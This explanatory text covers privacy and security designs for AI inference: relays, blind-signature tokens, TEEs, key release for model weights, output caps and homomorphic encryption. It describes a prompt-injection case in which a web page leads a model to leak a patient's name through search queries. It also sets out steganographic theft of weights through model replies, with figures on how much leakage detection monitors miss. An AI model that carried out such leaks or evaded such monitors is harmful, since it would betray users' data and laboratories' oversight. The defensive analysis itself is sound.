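Encryption to the TEE hides the record, but the service would still learn the hospital's IP address. Oblivious HTTP (OHTTP) prevents this by dividing the information between two companies. The client encrypts its request with the gateway's public key and sends it to a relay run by a different company. The relay removes the IP address and passes the ciphertext to the gateway, which decrypts it.

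OHTTP uses a scheme called HPKE (hybrid public key encryption). It combines a public-key method for agreeing on a key with fast secret-key encryption for the data. In its Diffie-Hellman form, the gateway has a long-lived secret number s and publishes S = gˢ. The client then does the following:

- It picks a fresh secret number c and computes C = gᶜ.
- It computes Sᶜ and derives an encryption key from it.
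- It encrypts the request with this key and sends the ciphertext together with C.

The gateway computes Cˢ, which equals Sᶜ, so it obtains the same key as the client. The client doesn't need to exchange messages with the gateway first, which suits a connection through a relay. The gateway encrypts its reply with a key derived from the same secret.

For WhatsApp, the network company Fastly runs the relay and Meta runs the gateway. Fastly can see the user's IP address but cannot decrypt the request. Meta can decrypt the outer layer, which contains a valid token but no IP address. Neither company can read the messages, because they are encrypted with RA-TLS and can be decrypted only inside the TEE. But if the two companies compared their records, they could probably match many IP addresses to requests by time and size.

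Google also sends requests for its Private AI Compute through relays run by other companies. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the auditor NCC Group found a timing leak in the relay system that could unmask users under certain conditions, and that Google rated the risk as low.

Cohere instead uses OHTTP itself to protect the prompt, by keeping the HPKE key inside the TEE. Its *Security Model* describes no independent relay, and each customer has dedicated machines, so Cohere can presumably tell which customer is sending a request. A relay would also hide less about a hospital than about a private person, since the hospital has a contract with the service and pays from an account.

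**Anonymous tokens.** A service still has to reject unauthorized clients and limit how much each client uses. An ordinary login would do both, but it would also identify the client, which would make the relay pointless. *Anonymous credentials*, an illustrated primer, describes a system in which an issuer checks the user's identity in the normal way and provides a credential that the user can later show to a website without being identified.

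A blind signature is one way to make such a token. In the RSA version, the issuer publishes two numbers, n and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. The issuer chooses them so that raising a value to the power e and then to the power d, modulo n, gives back the original value.

1. The client picks a random token t and a random number r, and sends m = H(t) × rᵉ mod n.
2. The issuer checks the client's account and returns mᵈ, which equals H(t)ᵈ × r mod n.
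3. The client divides by r and is left with H(t)ᵈ, the issuer's signature on t.
4. Later, through the relay, the client presents t and the signature. The service raises the signature to the power e and checks that the result is H(t).

The issuer has only handled m, which could belong to any token because r is random. The issuer therefore cannot connect t with the account, even if it has recorded everything. The service can store t to stop the client from using it again.

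WhatsApp's tokens work a limited number of times. In Private AI Compute, a separate server checks the device's credentials and exchanges them for a token. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), this means the user's identity is never sent with the data.

Tokens and relays keep users anonymous only if everyone uses the same public keys. If the issuer signed each person's tokens with a different key, that key would identify the person, as would a personal gateway key. Meta therefore distributes both keys through Fastly. Even so, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), an audit by the security company Trail of Bits, lists changing either key as a way to identify users.

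### Stopping an operator from singling out one user

A TEE can fail if someone opens the server and reads its memory bus, or finds a bug in one version of its firmware. If the operator could send a chosen person's requests to that machine, one broken TEE would be enough to spy on anyone. Non-targetability means an attacker cannot attack a particular user without trying to compromise the whole system.

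The relay and the token provide most of this protection. Meta's gateway does not receive the user's IP address or account when it chooses a TEE, so it cannot direct a particular user's request to a chosen machine. If a service chooses at random among 1,000 machines, an attacker who controls one of them has a 0.1 per cent chance of receiving a given request, and would need to control 500 to have a 50 per cent chance.

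Meta makes an exception for some features. Once the gateway has chosen a TEE, further traffic may go there directly over Meta's own network, where Meta may see the user's IP address. The orchestrator must then connect to other machines, such as those that run the models. Meta relies on choosing these machines at random, keeping the pool above a minimum size and strictly limiting retries. The retry limit matters because an operator can always break a connection to force another random choice. In the example above, an attacker who could force 1,000 choices would have a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of reaching the compromised machine, compared with 0.3 per cent for three choices.

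The relay's operator knows users' addresses and might try to send one user's traffic to fake servers. This doesn't work in Meta's design because the client encrypts the request to the gateway's public key, and only Meta holds the private key.

Non-targetability limits an attacker's ability to choose whose data to intercept, but it doesn't limit how much data leaks overall. An attacker who controls one compromised machine in 1,000 would still get about 0.1 per cent of all requests. A hospital that sends 10,000 records in separate sessions should expect about ten of them to reach that machine, though the attacker could not choose which. Patient records usually contain names, so the attacker could usually tell whose they were.

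Each of Meta's confidential virtual machines serves many users, so a break-in through a software bug could expose several people's messages. Cohere gives each customer a separate vault on dedicated machines, which keeps other customers out. But anyone with access to the data centre's records can then tell which machines to attack to get a certain hospital's prompts.

### What companies have deployed

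The systems differ in who holds which role. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, handles requests that are too demanding for an Apple device to process itself. It originally ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. In June 2026 Apple announced that some of the work would move to Google Cloud (InfoQ, *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time*, 2026). Google is the compute provider there, and Apple owns the models, which it built with technology from Google's Gemini models. The machines use Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip.

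Apple no longer controls the hardware, so it added protections beyond ordinary confidential computing. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the system. Attestation for any component that could leak user data if compromised must use at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so a stolen signing key from one chip maker is not enough to forge it. The keys that decrypt users' requests are kept in a separate confidential virtual machine that receives no outside input, which makes them harder to steal through a bug in the inference software.

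Apple alone approves the software, and its devices reject anything else. This keeps Google from substituting a program, but users are protected from Apple only if outsiders can examine what it approves. *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes how Apple opened the original system to outside researchers. For the Google Cloud version, Apple promised to publish all the programs and give researchers access to live machines. It also said the full set of protections would arrive gradually during a summer preview.

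Google's Private AI Compute runs AI features for devices such as its Pixel phones. Google owns the models, operates the machines and designs the accelerators, called TPUs. It uses AMD's TEE for the CPUs, but for the TPUs it relies on what it calls a hardened platform, with properties "comparable to a typical TEE". An outside chip maker therefore vouches for only part of the system.

The client also depends on Google's own checks. A Google service compares each server's attestation with internal reference values and gives a secret key to those that pass. The client talks only to servers that can show they hold this key. In November 2025 Google published hashes of its server programs and a summary of an outside audit by NCC Group (2025), which noted several limits on what it could cover. Google planned to let experts inspect the attestation evidence in a later release. WhatsApp users can check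 more because the app itself verifies AMD's signature and requires an entry in Cloudflare's log.

Cohere's customers should not have to trust either Cohere or the cloud company. Cohere has made its build process for the virtual machine's image open source and reproducible, so an outsider can build the image from the code and compare hashes. The hospital no longer has to trust Cohere's staff, but it must still trust Cohere's code, or someone who has read it. Some firmware from the chip maker and the cloud platform is closed source, so outsiders can check only its version.

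OpenAI has disclosed the least. On 25 November 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that a small group of customers was testing a service called Private Inference. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites OpenAI's product page, the service combines confidential computing with verifiable controls, is in alpha and has no published price. The technology site IT之家 reports that OpenAI has not said how the service works, who the customers are or when it will launch more widely.

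*OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description, "attested confidential environments". This suggests remote attestation but doesn't specify whether customers check the attestation themselves, which log or published code they can compare it with, or whether a relay hides who sent the prompt. In a job advertisement, OpenAI says it wants to keep users' data private "even from OpenAI". The advertisement mentions ChatGPT and future consumer devices as well as business services.

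| System | Prompt hidden from | Hardware owner | What outsiders can inspect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute, Apple chips | Apple | Apple | The system's software, through Apple's research programme | In use, introduced in 2024 |
| Apple Private Cloud Compute, Google Cloud | Apple and Google | Google | Apple has promised all programs and access to live machines | Announced June 2026, with protections phased in during a summer preview |
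| Google Private AI Compute | Google | Google | Program hashes and an audit summary; access to attestation evidence planned as of November 2025 | In use, introduced in 2025 |
| WhatsApp Private Processing | Meta, WhatsApp and the relay | Meta | Log entries, and programs for eligible researchers, but not models or system prompts | In use |
| Cohere Model Vault Encrypted | Cohere and the cloud company | A cloud company that Cohere does not name in its security documents | Build process, container images and policies, but not all firmware | Documented for customers; no launch date given there |
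| OpenAI Private Inference | OpenAI (stated aim) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Alpha test with a few customers since November 2026 |

Every system in the table is meant to hide prompts from the model owner, which is a stronger goal than hiding them from a cloud company. The model owner writes or chooses the software in the TEE, so attestation alone cannot protect the user from the owner. A hospital that mainly distrusts its cloud company could accept any of these designs that publishes enough to verify the TEE. A hospital that distrusts the model owner should give most weight to the column on inspection.

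### History, caches and logs

Continuing a conversation requires a record of earlier messages, but thieves can steal stored conversations and courts can order a company to produce them. The essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* cites a copyright lawsuit between the *New York Times* and OpenAI, which forced OpenAI to produce 20 million chats. A service that keeps no readable copies could not hand over readable chats in such a case.

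Meta stores the conversation history on the user's device. The phone resends the whole conversation with every new message, and the TEE discards it after replying. Meta also turns off persistent key-value caching, so each request's cache lasts only until the request ends. This avoids the danger described earlier, that someone could reconstruct a prompt from a stored cache.

Without a cache that lasts between exchanges, the service has to reprocess the whole conversation each time. Suppose each of 20 exchanges adds 500 tokens. A service with a lasting cache processes each token once, for a total of 10,000. Without one, it processes 500 tokens for the first exchange, 1,000 for the second and 10,000 for the last, for a total of 105,000. The difference could matter a good deal for long documents.

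A service can also store the history encrypted and leave the key with the user. Confer, a chat service founded by Signal co-creator Moxie Marlinspike, runs its models in a TEE and encrypts saved chats with keys from the user's devices. The TEE has the plaintext only while it processes a request.

Logs can also store prompt text, because engineers need error messages to find faults, and an error message can easily include part of a prompt. In Private Processing, a filter inside the TEE lets out only message types that Meta has approved in advance. The filter's rules are part of the measured software, so Meta cannot loosen them without changing the measurement.

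### Searches and tools outside the TEE

When a model looks something up, it has to send a query to a database or website. If the hospital keeps its reference documents in a database inside another TEE, the model's TEE can check that TEE's attestation and send the query over an encrypted connection, much as Meta's orchestrator does with its models. An ordinary database or website has to receive the query in readable form, so its operator can read it.

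When WhatsApp's AI searches the web, a model in the TEE writes a search query based on the user's prompt and the conversation. The query leaves the TEE in plaintext, passes through Meta's ordinary systems and goes to an outside search company. Meta does not attach the user's identity, limits each query to 100 characters and allows at most five queries per prompt. Users can see the exact wording afterwards, and they can turn web search off.

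Five queries of 100 characters can still carry 500 characters out of the TEE for each prompt. If a doctor asked about a patient with a rare disease, the diagnosis, age and town would fit into one query. The TEE's hardware protection doesn't prevent this because the program is working as intended.

Attackers could exploit the same route through prompt injection, by hiding instructions in text that the model will read. A web page might contain an instruction to include the patient's name in the next search. Meta states in its list of threats that prompt injection exposes nothing to outsiders, because features built on Private Processing share no data with anyone else. Web search is an exception, and Meta limits the number of queries partly because of the risk of prompt injection. Meta keeps private the model and system prompt that determine what goes into a query, so researchers cannot examine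 them directly.

Google's rule for Private AI Compute is that no user data leaves the protected environment "without explicit user intent or action". This protection depends on what counts as intent. A person who asks for the latest treatment guidelines may not realise that the question will go to a search engine. Apple names tool use by AI agents as one reason for moving work to Google Cloud, but does not explain in its announcement what data those tools receive. An agent that books an appointment or updates a patient's file has to give the receiving system readable details, and that system's security determines who else can read them.

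## How model weights are kept from the compute provider

The laboratory's weights are also secret and stored on the cloud company's machines, and a thief needs to copy them only once. Their size helps protect them, because hundreds of gigabytes are harder to transfer unnoticed than one patient's record.

In a 2025 whitepaper, Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic set out a reference design for this problem. They treat hiding the weights and hiding the prompts as separate goals, and a service can achieve one without the other. For instance, if the cloud company's front end decrypts requests before passing them to the TEE, the company can read every prompt but not the weights.

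### From the laboratory to the accelerator

The design uses envelope encryption, in which a data key encrypts the weights and a wrapping key encrypts the data key. A key-management service (the key service) holds the wrapping key and never releases it. The service unwraps data keys itself, and only for callers that satisfy its access policy. It therefore handles a 32-byte key instead of 810 gigabytes of weights.

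Write W for the weights, D for the data key and K for the wrapping key. The weights then travel as follows:

1. The laboratory computes Enc(D, W), and the key service computes Enc(K, D). The laboratory stores both results with the cloud company.
2. The cloud company starts a TEE containing a program called the loader, which copies in the encrypted weights.
3. The loader generates a temporary key pair. It sends the key service Enc(K, D) and an attestation report that covers the temporary public key.
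4. The key service checks the report and compares the measurements with its policy. If they match, it recovers D, encrypts it with the temporary public key and sends it back.
5. The loader recovers D, decrypts the weights inside the TEE and passes them to the accelerator over the protected link.

The cloud company relays these messages and stores the files, but it handles only ciphertext. It can still keep that ciphertext for years in the hope that someone steals the key or breaks the cipher.

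The size of the weights is also a practical problem because every cipher limits how much data one key can safely protect. AES-GCM further limits each message to about 69 gigabytes, so the laboratory has to split an 810-gigabyte file into at least 12 pieces.

NVIDIA describes a similar process for its own hardware, in which any component that can read weights, prompts, replies, key-value caches or intermediate results must run inside the attested virtual machine. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* presents key release as a way for laboratories to supply their models to customers who insist on using their own server rooms. The hospital could then run the model or switch it off, but not copy it.

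Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) sketches a variant for accelerators that lack full confidential computing. A small loader runs in its own virtual machine, and the rest of the serving software uses it as if it were an accelerator. Most of the serving software stays outside that virtual machine and can change often without putting the weights at risk. The loader accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build server, which signs code only after several engineers have reviewed it.

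This variant hides less from the compute provider than the full reference design does. Anthropic said it would rely on its compute providers for the physical security of the data centre and for the hypervisor that isolates the loader, because methods for sharing encrypted host memory with accelerators were not yet well established. It described the work as early research and did not announce a product.

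### Who controls the key service

The key service's policy determines which software is trusted, so anyone who can change the policy can get the weights. Suppose the policy releases D only to a TEE with a certain measurement and with debugging switched off. An intruder who takes over the laboratory's administrator account at the cloud company can add a second rule that releases D to the intruder's own account. The intruder can then download the encrypted weights from storage and obtain D without breaking the encryption or the attestation.

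Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run the key service. The compute provider's built-in service is the most convenient, and some of these services can already process attestation reports. However, the provider runs the service and could bypass its rules, so this option protects the weights from someone who steals a disk but not from the provider.

The laboratory can instead run the key service on its own machine, so that an intruder in its cloud account can't edit the policy. But the laboratory then has to build a secure service and write the code that checks attestation reports, and a mistake in that code could let a false report through. Key requests also have to cross an outside network.

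The third option is to run the key service in the TEE alongside the model. The key is created there and never leaves, so neither company's administrators can fetch it. Restarting is difficult because some TEEs based on virtual machines have no confidential storage that survives a shutdown. One workaround is to keep a TEE running at all times with the key in its encrypted memory. If it lost power, the key would be gone, and the laboratory would have to supply the weights again.

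| Place of the key service | Who could get the key by changing or bypassing the policy | Main new difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company's built-in service | The cloud company, or an intruder in the laboratory's account there | None; this is the easiest to set up |
| Laboratory's own machine | The laboratory's administrators, or an intruder on that machine | Building the service and checking attestation correctly |
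| Inside the TEE | Nobody, unless the TEE or its program has a flaw | Keeping the key through a restart |

Wherever the laboratory runs the key service, it can log every key release and look for unexpected ones. For an especially risky model, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when a TEE needs to load the weights.

Anthropic is also exploring independent key services, run by other parties that validate the code themselves. If decryption required two such services to agree, an intruder would have to corrupt both.

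These protections don't cover copies of the weights that the laboratory keeps elsewhere. When training ends, the weights are normally in plaintext on its own machines. The laboratory can destroy those copies after encrypting the weights, or it can also run the last stages of training in a TEE, so that its staff never have a plaintext copy.

### Withdrawing access from old versions

Suppose someone finds a bug in version 5 of the loader that lets an attacker run arbitrary code inside the TEE. The laboratory fixes it in version 6 and upgrades all its servers, but forgets to remove version 5's measurement from the policy's approved list. An attacker who controls a host can start version 5 again on a genuine processor. The attestation report is accurate and the measurement is still on the approved list, so the key service releases the data key. The attacker then uses the bug to read the weights.

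Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" (an enclave is a TEE). The laboratory prevents it by deleting a version's measurement from the policy when it retires that version. This is most urgent when the version is retired because of a security flaw. The laboratory has to do the same with outdated processor and accelerator firmware.

Deleting the entry stops only future releases. A TEE that is already running has the weights in memory, and the cloud company decides when to shut it down. If version 5 may have leaked the data key, the laboratory also has to encrypt the weights with a new key. Re-encrypting them does not help against an attacker who has the old key and a copy of the old ciphertext.

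### Why everyone needs to see the loader's code

The loader handles the decrypted weights and, in a service that also hides prompts from the cloud company, the decrypted prompts. A few extra lines of code in the loader could leak either. The laboratory therefore needs to know that the loader won't leak its weights, and the hospital that it won't leak the record. The cloud company also has an interest in what the loader does, because it must run the program without being able to inspect its memory, and the program might attack its other systems.

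Pattern Labs and Anthropic offer two solutions. The laboratory and the cloud company can share the loader's source code only with each other, but then the hospital has to trust their word. Alternatively, they can publish the code so that the hospital, or an expert it hires, can read it. Publishing the code need not reveal anything valuable, because a well-designed loader contains no secrets and works with many different models. The weights and the model's design arrive later as encrypted data.

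The TEE runs and measures a compiled program, so reading the source code can't rule out functions added during compilation. A laboratory compiling the program could add a function that copies prompts, or a cloud company could add one that copies weights. An intruder on the build machine could add either without the machine owner's knowledge. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 security talk on a set of TEE build tools that developers downloaded over an unencrypted connection, where anyone with access to the network could have replaced the tools.

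A reproducible build, such as Cohere's, solves this because anyone who compiles the published source with the specified tools gets the same file, bit for bit, and therefore the same measurement. Every stage must be reproducible, including packaging the program into a container and the container into a TEE image. Where that is impossible, specialists can use analysis tools to compare the compiled program with the source, but this takes more work and leaves more room for error.

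The signature check in Anthropic's variant gives a narrower assurance. With it, Anthropic can confirm that its own engineers approved the code, and the cloud company can't substitute another program. It gives little assurance to users who distrust Anthropic, because Anthropic controls both the reviewers and the signing key.

### What the highest security levels require

The usual scale for weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND. The scale has five levels, each defined by the attackers a system could plausibly stop. A system at Security Level 4 (SL4) should stop most standard operations by the world's leading cyber-capable institutions, and one at SL5 should stop most of their top-priority operations.

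RAND includes confidential computing for weights in use at SL4 and SL5. According to a summary by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, both levels require that the TEE resist physical attacks, that the key encrypting the weights be generated inside it and stay there, and that all code in it be specified in advance, audited and signed. The key requirement effectively rules out the first two places for the key service.

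| | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent layers of security | Four | Eight |
| Weights in use | In a TEE that meets the three requirements above | The same, plus formal verification of key hardware components |
| Weights in storage | Protected by hardware, since RAND no longer trusts software assurances at this level | On a network cut off from the outside world, except for production use |
| Recovering a lost key | Not specifically excluded | No alternative way to obtain it |

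The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the strategic next step for weight security, but they considered it not ready for production in mid-2024. RAND judged that nobody could achieve SL5 at that time.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since drafted detailed requirements in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The machines that hold the weights sit in a separate zone within a network that has no outside connections, so the standard covers only a laboratory's internal use of a model and would not let a hospital, for example, send prompts over the internet.

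According to the draft, NVIDIA's current Blackwell accelerators also fall short of this standard in two ways. Their memory isolation and code checks depend on a TEE in the CPU, and makers of commercial hardware exclude physical attacks from the protection they promise. The second shortfall already matters at SL4, where RAND requires the TEE to resist physical attacks. A cloud company keeps the accelerators in its own building, so a laboratory that rents them cannot prevent these attacks by restricting physical access.

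Signed code is also open to what Thiergart and colleagues call a composition attack, in which an attacker combines approved operations to export data. For example, one approved program might copy part of the memory to a new location, and another might send the contents of that location to the host. One remedy is for the accelerator's firmware to check the whole sequence of tasks. Another is to merge the operations into larger programs that experts have examined as a unit, and allow only those programs to run.

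Laboratories are still some way from these levels. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart estimated that most leading laboratories had about finished SL2 and were moving to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. No laboratory had published its level, so this is her own impression.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

A service has to send out replies, and these carry information about the weights. Someone can send a model many prompts, collect the replies and train a second model to imitate them, which is known as distillation. The second model may reproduce much of what makes the original valuable without copying its weights exactly. Other forms of model extraction try to calculate some of the weights from the outputs.

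A TEE does not protect against this, because the attacker is an ordinary user and the program is working as intended. The laboratory can limit how many prompts each customer sends, but an attacker may open many accounts. RAND points out that an intruder with an employee's password could also reset a customer's usage counter. The anonymous tokens described in the previous section make the problem harder, since they prevent the laboratory from linking requests from the same customer.

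Response times can also reveal information about a model, so RAND's list for SL5 includes making every inference take the same time. RAND's experts were very uncertain about how well most other AI-specific defences work.

### Limiting what can leave

In a more direct theft, an intruder takes control of the serving software, reads the weights and hides them in replies that look ordinary, a technique called steganography. An accomplice outside collects the replies as a normal user. Because the weights are large, limiting outgoing data can defend against this theft. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the principle that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, an attacker cannot have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method.

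Take weights of 1 terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits, and a service that produces 1 billion output tokens a day. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most log₂ 100,000 bits, or about 17. If every bit of every reply carried stolen weights, the theft would take

8 × 10¹² ÷ (10⁹ × 17) ≈ 470 days.

By then the laboratory would probably have a newer model, and users would have noticed the gibberish replies long before. But a service with 100 billion tokens a day would leak the same weights in under five days. The attacker can also compress the weights first. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) warns that this makes theft considerably more practical. In the first example, a copy compressed to a quarter of its size would leak in about 118 days.

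Compression can help the defence too. Ordinary text is predictable, so it compresses much better than weights do. If the gateway could compress normal replies to an average of 2 bits per token, the laboratory could cap outgoing data at that level without affecting users. Replies full of stolen weights would not compress and would exceed the cap. At 2 bits per token, stealing the terabyte would take at least 4,000 days. Images need far more data than text, so *Aggressive Compression* suggests running the language model on separate servers from those that assemble the final output, with a strict limit on the data sent between them.

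Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others considered them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. A limit's effectiveness depends heavily on who enforces it. Thiergart and colleagues want a physical restriction on the connection, which works only if the building's operator is trustworthy. Anthropic has suggested putting the limit in the loader. The cloud company could not remove it there without changing the measurement, but an intruder who had taken over the loader could.

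### Checking replies for hidden weights

The laboratory can also repeat some of the inference on a trusted machine and see whether it gets the same reply. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, developed this method. It relies on the fact that the randomness in a model's replies comes from a number called the seed. In one common procedure, the software calculates a score for each possible next token, adds a random amount derived from the seed, and picks the token with the highest total:

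y* = the token i with the largest value of lᵢ/T + gᵢ

Here lᵢ is the model's raw score for token i, T is a setting that controls how varied the replies are, and gᵢ is the random amount. Anyone with the model, the prompt and the seed can recompute y*. If the server sent a different token, it may have been hiding data.

The trusted machine can check the whole reply in a single prefill, which is typically three to five times as efficient as decoding it again. It can also check a random sample of replies, provided the attacker cannot predict which ones.

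Honest servers do not always produce identical results, because computers round numbers and the result depends slightly on the order in which they add them. When two tokens are almost tied, this difference can change which one is chosen. Rinberg and colleagues found that about 2 per cent of tokens could change in this way. An attacker can hide data in the choice between these tokens, so the check limits the leak but does not stop it.

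Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models of 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts from real conversations. They classed a token as safe if rounding could plausibly explain it. They classed any other token as suspicious if the model ranked it among its top choices, and as dangerous if not. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, they calculated that an attacker could use less than 0.5 per cent of the channel, which would slow a theft at least 200-fold. In their example of a 1-terabyte model and about a terabyte of traffic a day, the theft would take over 200 days instead of one.

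Rinberg and colleagues give a false-alarm rate below 10⁻² in their abstract but 10⁻² per cent, a hundred times lower, in their list of contributions. If the lower rate applies to each token, a service that checked a billion tokens a day would still have 100,000 false alarms daily. They leave each laboratory to decide how to combine the evidence from many tokens.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) addresses that problem with a monitor that keeps a running score, starting at 1. (Warr, who works at Anthropic, is an author of both papers.) If at most 10 per cent of honest replies contain a mismatch too wide for rounding to explain easily, the monitor might multiply the score by 5.5 for each reply with such a mismatch and by 0.5 for every other reply. The average factor for honest traffic is then at most 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1,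 so the score has no tendency to grow. The score climbs if an attacker causes more mismatches.

The actual monitor averages seven such scores and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. On honest traffic, such a score has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200. Allowing for calibration errors, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues put the total risk of a false alarm at 1 per cent, however long the monitor runs. The guarantee holds only while the prompts and serving software resemble those used for calibration.

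They tested two attackers on four models, using simulated streams of 250 replies. The weaker attacker doesn't know the seed and cannot tell which tokens the check expects. The monitor caught this attacker in every stream, after a median of 6 to 14 replies depending on the model, and never raised a false alarm. They also tried the 2025 classification as an alarm that goes off at the first dangerous token. This alarm went off in every honest stream and missed the weaker attacker entirely, because that attacker uses only highly ranked tokens.

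The stronger attacker knows the seed and changes tokens only in near-ties. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor caught this attacker in every stream when it leaked 0.0258 bits per token, after a median of 85 replies. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the monitor never caught the attacker, even at 0.0304 bits per token, because honest replies from that model already contain many wide mismatches.

| Situation, for 1 terabyte and 1 billion tokens a day | Usable bits per token | Days to steal the weights |
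|---|---|---|
| No defence | 17 | 470 |
| Outgoing data capped after compression | 2 | 4,000 |
| 200-fold slowdown reported by Rinberg and colleagues | 0.085 | 94,000 |
| Highest leak that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues' monitor missed on Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.0304 | 263,000 |

The last figure is about 720 years, or about seven years for a service with 100 times the traffic. These results assume that the intruder has no other way to get the weights out, such as through the timing of replies, and that the gateway, the logs and the checking machine are all trustworthy. If the cloud company is the suspect, those parts have to run somewhere else or in their own TEEs. The check also needs the prompts in plaintext, so a service that hides them from the laboratory would have to run it in a TEE too.

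A small secret could still leak quickly, as Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge. At 0.0304 bits per token, a 256-bit data key would leak in about 8,400 tokens, or about 30 replies of 280 tokens each. The cloud company already stores the encrypted weights, so anyone who obtained the key and a copy of those weights could decrypt the whole model. The loader should therefore erase the key as soon as it has decrypted the weights, and the software that chooses the tokens should never have access to it.

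## Computing on data that stays encrypted

A TEE still decrypts the patient's record, so the hospital has to trust the companies that made the chips. Two cryptographic methods avoid this. Homomorphic encryption keeps the data encrypted while the server calculates. Secure multi-party computation (MPC) divides the work among several machines, each holding random-looking fragments of the data, and no single machine can read the data from its own fragments. Both are much slower than trusted hardware, and most homomorphic systems leave the weights readable on the server.

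### Adding and multiplying ciphertexts

Homomorphic schemes hide a number behind a random mask and a small error, called noise. Take a toy version in which the hospital's secret key is s = 123 and all arithmetic keeps only the last four digits (modulo 10,000). To encrypt a number m, the hospital picks a random mask a and a small error e, and computes

b = a × s + 100m + e

The ciphertext is the pair (a, b). For m = 5, with a = 4,321 and e = 2, the ciphertext is (4,321, 1,985), and for m = 7, with a = 2,468 and e = 3, it is (2,468, 4,267). To decrypt, the hospital subtracts a × s from b, which gives 502 and 703, then divides by 100 and rounds to get 5 and 7.

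The server can add the two numbers without the key by adding the pairs, which gives (6,789, 6,252). The hospital decrypts this to 1,205, divides by 100 to get 12.05, and rounds to 12. The errors of 2 and 3 have also been added, so the result has an error of 5.

Anyone could guess a key this small. An example from Zama (2026), a company that develops homomorphic encryption, uses a longer key of about 900 secret bits and arithmetic modulo 2⁶⁴. Even with a key that long, an attacker who knew enough of the messages could solve for it with ordinary algebra if there were no noise.

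Multiplication makes the noise grow faster. The scaled values 502 and 703 multiply to 352,906, and dividing by 100 twice gives 35.29. Errors of 0.02 and 0.03 have become an error of 0.29. The scaled product, 352,906, is also too large for a modulus of 10,000, so real systems start with a huge modulus and use up part of it with each multiplication. *Cachemir*, a 2026 system for language models, starts with a modulus 1,763 bits long. Multiplying two ciphertexts also produces a term containing s², which the server removes with an evaluation key. The hospital supplies this key, an encrypted form of its secret key, in advance.

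When too little of the modulus is left, the server must refresh the ciphertext by bootstrapping. In effect, it runs decryption under encryption, using an encrypted copy of the secret key, and gets a new ciphertext of the same number with room for more multiplications. A language model needs thousands of bootstraps, and *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured 19 to 34 milliseconds per bootstrap on a single GPU.

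### Packing many numbers together

Most encrypted language models use CKKS, a scheme that Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song published in 2017. A CKKS ciphertext holds a list of numbers, typically 32,768, in positions called slots. One addition or multiplication acts on every slot at once. The server cannot pick out a single slot, but it can rotate the list, shifting every entry by the same number of places.

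This is enough to multiply an encrypted list by a matrix of weights. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, describe the usual method, which goes through the matrix by its diagonals. Suppose the matrix has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the encrypted list is (5, 6):

- The main diagonal is (1, 4). Multiplying it slot by slot with (5, 6) gives (5, 24).
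- The other diagonal is (2, 3). Multiplying it with the rotated list (6, 5) gives (12, 15).
- The sum is (17, 39), which is the correct product.

A layer of Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, works with lists of 4,096 and 14,336 numbers, and how the software arranges them greatly affects the running time. Fan and colleagues first adapted THOR, a layout designed for a smaller model. Each layer then needed 425,984 separately encoded pieces of weights, and preparing them took 28 of the 44 seconds spent on matrix arithmetic. A new layout that reuses the pieces cut the time for all 32 layers from 1,652 to 366 seconds on the same GPU.

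### Softmax and other non-linear functions

Softmax turns a list of attention scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. CKKS supports only addition and multiplication, so the server has to replace the exponential and the division with polynomials.

A polynomial approximation is accurate only over a limited interval. For example, 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 approximates eˣ. At x = −1 it gives 0.33, close to the correct value of 0.37, but at x = −10 it gives −126 when the correct value is almost zero. Better-fitted polynomials have the same weakness. Covering a wider interval requires a higher-degree polynomial, which means more multiplications and often more bootstrapping.

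Language models make this worse because they produce a few numbers far larger than the rest. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, reduce these outliers without retraining the model. They put extra tokens in front of the prompt, which makes later values less extreme, and rotate the model's internal coordinates so that one large number becomes many moderate ones.

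To compute softmax, the server can shrink the scores until a simple polynomial works, then reverse the shrinking by repeated doubling. Squaring each softmax output and dividing by the sum of the squares gives the softmax of twice the original scores. For example, the scores 0 and 1 give 0.269 and 0.731. Squaring and dividing gives 0.119 and 0.881, which is the softmax of 0 and 2. Each doubling still needs a division, and the server usually has to bootstrap along the way.

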